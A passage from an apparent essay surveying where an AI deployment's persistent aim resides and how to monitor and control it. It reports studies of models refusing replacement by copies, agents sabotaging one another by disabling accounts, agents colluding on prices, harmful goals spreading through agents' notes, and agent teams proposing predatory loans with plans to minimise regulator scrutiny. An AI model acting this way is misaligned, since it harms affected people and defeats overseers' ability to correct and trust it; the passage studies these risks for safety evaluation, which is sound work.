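Some new software leaves more of the choice to the agent. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) runs an agent that keeps thinking between messages about whatever it finds interesting, with no checklist unless it writes one. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI is testing a mode for its coding agent, Codex, in which the agent gives itself follow-up tasks across sessions. An operator who switches on such a system has decided to have an agent but may not have decided what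 it will work on later. These systems give premise 4 little support, however, because an agent with one unbroken stream of thought is about as close to a persisting agent as current software comes.

### Whether a goal has a location

All these answers assume that a goal is located somewhere, which some philosophers doubt. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well an observer's model fits the system.

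Their main target is a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It treats behavior as directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it by assuming the system is trying to achieve that goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese gets the highest score, and one that wanders at random gets the lowest.

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that an observer has to decide what the goal is before calculating anything. A mouse in an ordinary maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same route. If there is a second mouse and each reacts to what it expects the other to do, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

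They also argue that part of an animal's goal can be outside the animal. A mouse might look only for something yellow and find cheese every time, because the cheese is the only yellow thing in its maze. The coding sessions in Anthropic's website project were a little like this. Each session could fix a failing feature without aiming for the finished website, because the features on the list together made up the website.

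Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't store goals in any standard form, since very different weights can do the same job. The experiment is modest, though, and the program may have failed for other reasons.

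In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success by looking at a model's activity while it worked. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate grids with walls and reach a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but it did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid, so it wasn't just relying on a familiar layout.

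The model's behavior was harder to interpret when the grid contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it. In a grid with no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves there were toward the key. An observer could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or that its only goal was to reach the goal square and it was easily distracted.

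Arghal and colleagues then trained other programs to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves mostly made sense on that map. The map helps show whether a model that moves the wrong way isn't aiming for the goal or has the goal's location wrong, which can't be determined from behavior alone.

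So a working model contains something that one can reasonably describe as a representation of its goal. But in this experiment the goal came from the prompt, and the internal map existed only while the model was running. The programmer's Tuesday session ends before lunch, and nothing runs until nine the next morning, so in between there is no internal activity to read and no behavior to observe. If Wednesday's session continues Tuesday's unfinished detour, the aim was preserved in the files, the weights or the people.

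A swap test could answer the factual question of which of them it was. The researchers would first have to make some choices, such as which model to swap in, what to leave in the blank files and how narrowly to describe the outcome. After that, the percentages would not depend on anyone's philosophical views.

Whether the same agent is there in the morning depends much more on how one describes it. In another of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a maintainer proposed to shut down the model's deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. The substitute was either an identical model or one from an unrelated series.

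| What the model had learned to call "I" | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (no extra training) | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The process now running | 11% | 5% |

The proposed replacement was the same in every row. A model that identified with its weights could accept an identical substitute because the same weights would continue elsewhere, but one that identified with the running process usually refused because it counted a perfect copy as someone else. Neither was mistaken about what would happen to the files, the weights or the work.

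Two observers could agree on every percentage in a swap test and make the same predictions about the deployment, yet still disagree about whether it is an agent. The most damaging result for premise 4 would be that the original model, with blank files and no instruction to do so, kept returning to the same outcome. The aim would then be in the weights, and it would be hard to deny that the same agent was present each day.

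## What the location of steering means for risk and control

If a swap test showed that the programmer's files carried nearly all of the aim, she might be relieved, because she can edit them. A critic made a similar argument in the comments under Soares's *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). If an AI "wants" an outcome only in the sense that it finds good ways to reach it when prompted to, people can control what it wants by "giving it a different prompt." Arguments for alarm about AI usually assume that people can't control or reliably test what an AI wants. The critic accused Soares of relying on two meanings of "want". Any system that completes a long task wants something in the weak sense, but only a system that wants something in a stronger sense would undermine safety measures to get it.

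Another commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop an opponent who refuses to move its pieces. The programmer's deployment may not resist interference either. If she replaces "keep the program working" with "shut the program down in an orderly way", the next session will probably start shutting it down.

Agents with broad permissions can still do harm while pursuing an ordinary aim set by a prompt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same server program in a different language. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts. Some newer models were much better at making peace, and 98% of Mythos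 5's runs ended in a truce. All three aims came from prompts, so a person could probably have ended the conflict by editing two of those prompts, but only if someone had been monitoring the copies.

### Files that agents write themselves

Because the sessions write the progress file, after a few months earlier sessions may have written most of what a new session reads. If the programmer writes a new prompt, it replaces only her earlier instructions. In the trading simulation of Menon and colleagues, some models kept pursuing profit after their instructions had changed, apparently because they had a long record of doing so.

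Across two agent systems and four models, *Bad Memory* (2026) found that outside content rarely led an agent to overwrite files it trusted, but that harmful instructions already in those files could influence its behavior in later sessions. An agent's own notes are among the files it trusts. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary agents sometimes carried out harmful goals left in the notes of agents that the researchers had prompted to be misaligned. Such goals could last through 100 unrelated sessions, and auditing the notes only partly prevented this.

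Written carriers still have a big advantage over weights, because people can read, audit and delete them. If Tuesday's session writes that the tests are pointless, the programmer can find and remove that line. She can also run Wednesday's session with and without the line and compare the results. A developer who suspects a bad disposition in a model's weights has no such line to delete. Retraining might remove the disposition or only make it harder to detect.

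But reading everything takes a lot of time, and the investigators of OpenAI's message board had to leave most of it to AI agents. A note can also look harmless by itself, as the instruction to refer complicated customers to the telephone line did. And deleting notes can erase a deployment's record of failed approaches without removing the aim, if the same model in the same situation would soon arrive at it again.

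### Many copies of one model

A single edit can correct many agents if they share one instruction file, but if each agent keeps its own notes, someone has to correct each set of notes separately. Similar agents may also have reached the same bad conclusion independently.

Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar context often act alike, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, several agents wrote stories with no guidance on the subject and titled them "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

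The location of steering matters even if it doesn't change how often each agent goes wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain harmful decision. If they decide independently, about ten will make it, and there will almost never be more than 30. If they all make the same decision, 99 times out of 100 none of them will make the harmful one, and the other time all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, so a company that tests one agent at a time can't tell the two cases apart.

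Similar agents may also coordinate without leaving a message that anyone could delete. In a pricing game, Anthropic told each agent to maximize its own profit and removed all direct communication. The agents still colluded by matching one another's prices on a public board. Someone could forbid this in their prompts, but would first have to notice the collusion from the prices.

An auditor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model, preferably one from a different family.

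### Deployments that people will not stop

Even someone who knows what to change may be unwilling to change it. Imagine a hospital that has used AI agents to schedule its operating rooms for three years. A manager discovers that the schedule increasingly favors short operations, because the hospital keeps whichever instructions produce the fewest delays. She could change the measure that afternoon. But she decides to wait until after the winter, because the hospital's funding depends on that measure, the surgeons have planned their weeks around the schedule, and nobody on the staff remembers how to make one by hand.

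The agents haven't resisted her, and would follow a new prompt if she wrote one. People keep the deployment on course because they depend on it, much as Weber thought people come to depend on a bureaucracy they can't easily replace. Old payroll software can be just as hard to switch off, but it does the same thing every month, while a deployment that steers may find new ways to favor short operations if someone blocks the old one.

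Dependence may also grow as the agents improve. A commenter on Soares's post argued that harder problems give people a reason to let the whole system act more freely. The hospital might begin by asking for a suggested schedule each morning, then let the agents book the rooms, and finally let them call in the staff. Each step saves work and makes a sudden return to the old way more disruptive.

### Teams of aligned models

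The division of work can also change what a deployment does, even when its model and prompts seem acceptable. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to both single agents and teams running on the same model. Ten tasks involved advising a business in situations based on US federal agencies' cases against companies, and two involved writing software. In the main experiment, which used Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average did better at the business goal but worse on ethics. For the advice tasks, a language model scored ethics by judging how well each proposal followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

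In a shorter account of the study, Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers. It also proposed a compliance plan meant to minimize scrutiny from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, single agents scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business on this task, while teams scored 0.35 and 0.8.

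Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals receive high ethics scores. But about 78% of the ethics gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest that agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without asking whether the whole plan was acceptable. When an agent did object, others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software teams, agents reviewing one another's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

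A newer model closed most of the gap on some tasks but not on others. This table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Treatment for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount on news recommendations, so the gap between them remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. One scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and the other had trouble following the teamwork instructions.

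Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the causes with five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even if the program treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

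Programs written by teams of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a news-recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An evaluator therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behavior from its model's ability or from the team's behavior on another task.

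Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to **diffusion of responsibility**, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harm, or try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, single agents' 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points after adjusting for these behaviors, though this was a statistical adjustment, not an experiment. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have exaggerated the connection. The connection was much weaker on the news task.

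The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The document was a list of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the teams' average score by 26 points, the document alone by 15, and both together by 32. Group chat and peer review didn't help reliably, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't help reliably either. The attorney general in the Buck case had a role like the safety lead's, because enforcing the trust was a specific duty of that office.

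Both studies concern a team's structure at one time, not whether an aim persists. Each team did one job, and nobody tested whether new agents would inherit a bad compromise. Responsibility could also diffuse over time, if the agent in Wednesday's session assumes that the agent in Tuesday's already checked the whole program. Researchers could test this by giving the sepsis task to nine sessions in a row instead of nine agents at once.

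### Safety arguments based on a model's goals

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that a safety case would fail if it relied on evidence that a model has no goal it pursues consistently in different contexts. Such a case assumes that a lasting harmful project needs an agent with a consistent goal, and concludes that the model won't carry out such a project.

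Anderson worries most that many agents could go wrong at once. Hundreds of agents at an AI company may work in the same codebase. Something in it might lead them all to misbehave, or one agent might pass a bad idea to the rest, although none of them would pursue the same goal elsewhere. Anderson accepts that this is less dangerous than a coordinated plot by agents with a hidden goal, and cites a study that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to mitigate for now.

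The objection is good because tests of a model's goals can't rule out a project carried in shared files. OpenAI's agents passed such a project to one another in July 2026. But Anderson's scenario doesn't require persistence, since a thousand agents could fail together for an hour and then stop. Shared files could make the failure last by putting the next day's agents in the same context.

Evidence that a model lacks stable goals is still useful. If the model does lack them, clearing the files and removing whatever prompted the agents to start the project should end it, whereas a model with a stable harmful goal would probably start again. A stronger safety case would add evidence that somebody monitors the files and that the agents stop when told to. The evidence about stopping would need to come from tests on groups, because work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, which Anderson also cites,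 shows that agents can each accept correction yet fail to accept it as a group.

### Who is responsible after the agents are gone

By the time anyone discovers a harm, the agents that caused it may no longer exist. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone's AI assistant starts a swarm of agents to speed up a home internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents have shut down, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

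Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to trace each AI action to a responsible person ("thin" identity). They also want it to sort AIs into lasting units with coherent goals ("thick" identity), so that penalties fall on the right AIs. They compare the problem to a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

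One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that identifiable people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its official acts would require a digital certificate, which the owners would give to an AI manager. The manager could then delegate limited powers to other AIs. The AI instances might change every half hour, but the A-corp would keep its property and obligations, just as a charity that maintains a bridge does when its staff change.

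Victims could then collect damages from the A-corp even if the instance that harmed them had ended. A court could also hold the owners responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to deter AIs too. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would try to avoid fines and share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money. Those that survived would be lasting entities with coherent goals and would respond to legal penalties.

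This would deliberately create a persisting agent, which cross-episode steering doesn't need, according to premise 4. It might make responsibility clearer, but competition for resources could favor A-corps that put their own survival first, as Kuipers argued it does among ordinary corporations.

The certificate wouldn't cover everything either, since agents that break into another company's systems are unlikely to present one. A fine can't directly deter managers from pursuing an aim that none of them has. Nobody at the customer-service company decided to lose difficult customers, so a fine would help mainly by giving someone a reason to find out why those customers were leaving.

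Thin identity alone would solve some simpler problems. If the programmer leaves and her old employer keeps paying for the agent, people with complaints could at least use a register of owners to find someone who can switch it off.

### What to test besides the model

Developers test a model before release, when no deployment has yet accumulated months of the model's notes. To find out what a deployment steers toward, an evaluator would need to test a current copy of it, including its files, tools and permissions.

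*SEABench* (2026) tests agents that update parts of their own setup. Safety failures occurred in 56% of cases involving updated tools and skills, 39% of those involving updated standing rules, and 37% of those involving updated memory. Often an agent turned something that suited one task into a general tool or rule, then applied it where it did harm. Failure rates also varied by model, with Kimi K2.5 failing in 61% of cases and GPT 5.6 Luna in 30%.

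Few published evaluations test groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, apart from some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

For a deployment like the programmer's or the hospital's, an evaluator could run these tests:

| Part of the deployment | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, tools and rules that agents wrote | Change the main instructions and keep everything else | Work continues toward the old outcome |
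| The choice of model | Switch models partway through a long job | The new model reads the same files differently |
| Copies | Put many runs in the same unusual situation | They all make the same mistake |
| Division of work | Give the same job to the team and to a single agent | Nobody on the team checks the whole result |
| Ratings and budgets | Block the usual way of scoring well, then continue selecting | A new harmful way of scoring well spreads |
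| People in charge | Rehearse a shutdown | Nobody knows how to do the work without the agents |

Testing each part separately could miss a problem that appears only when two parts are used together. A note that one model ignores may lead another to skip tests, and a model's bad habit may do no harm until someone gives the agent permission to publish. So an administrator who changes the default model would have to test the system again, even if nobody has edited a file.
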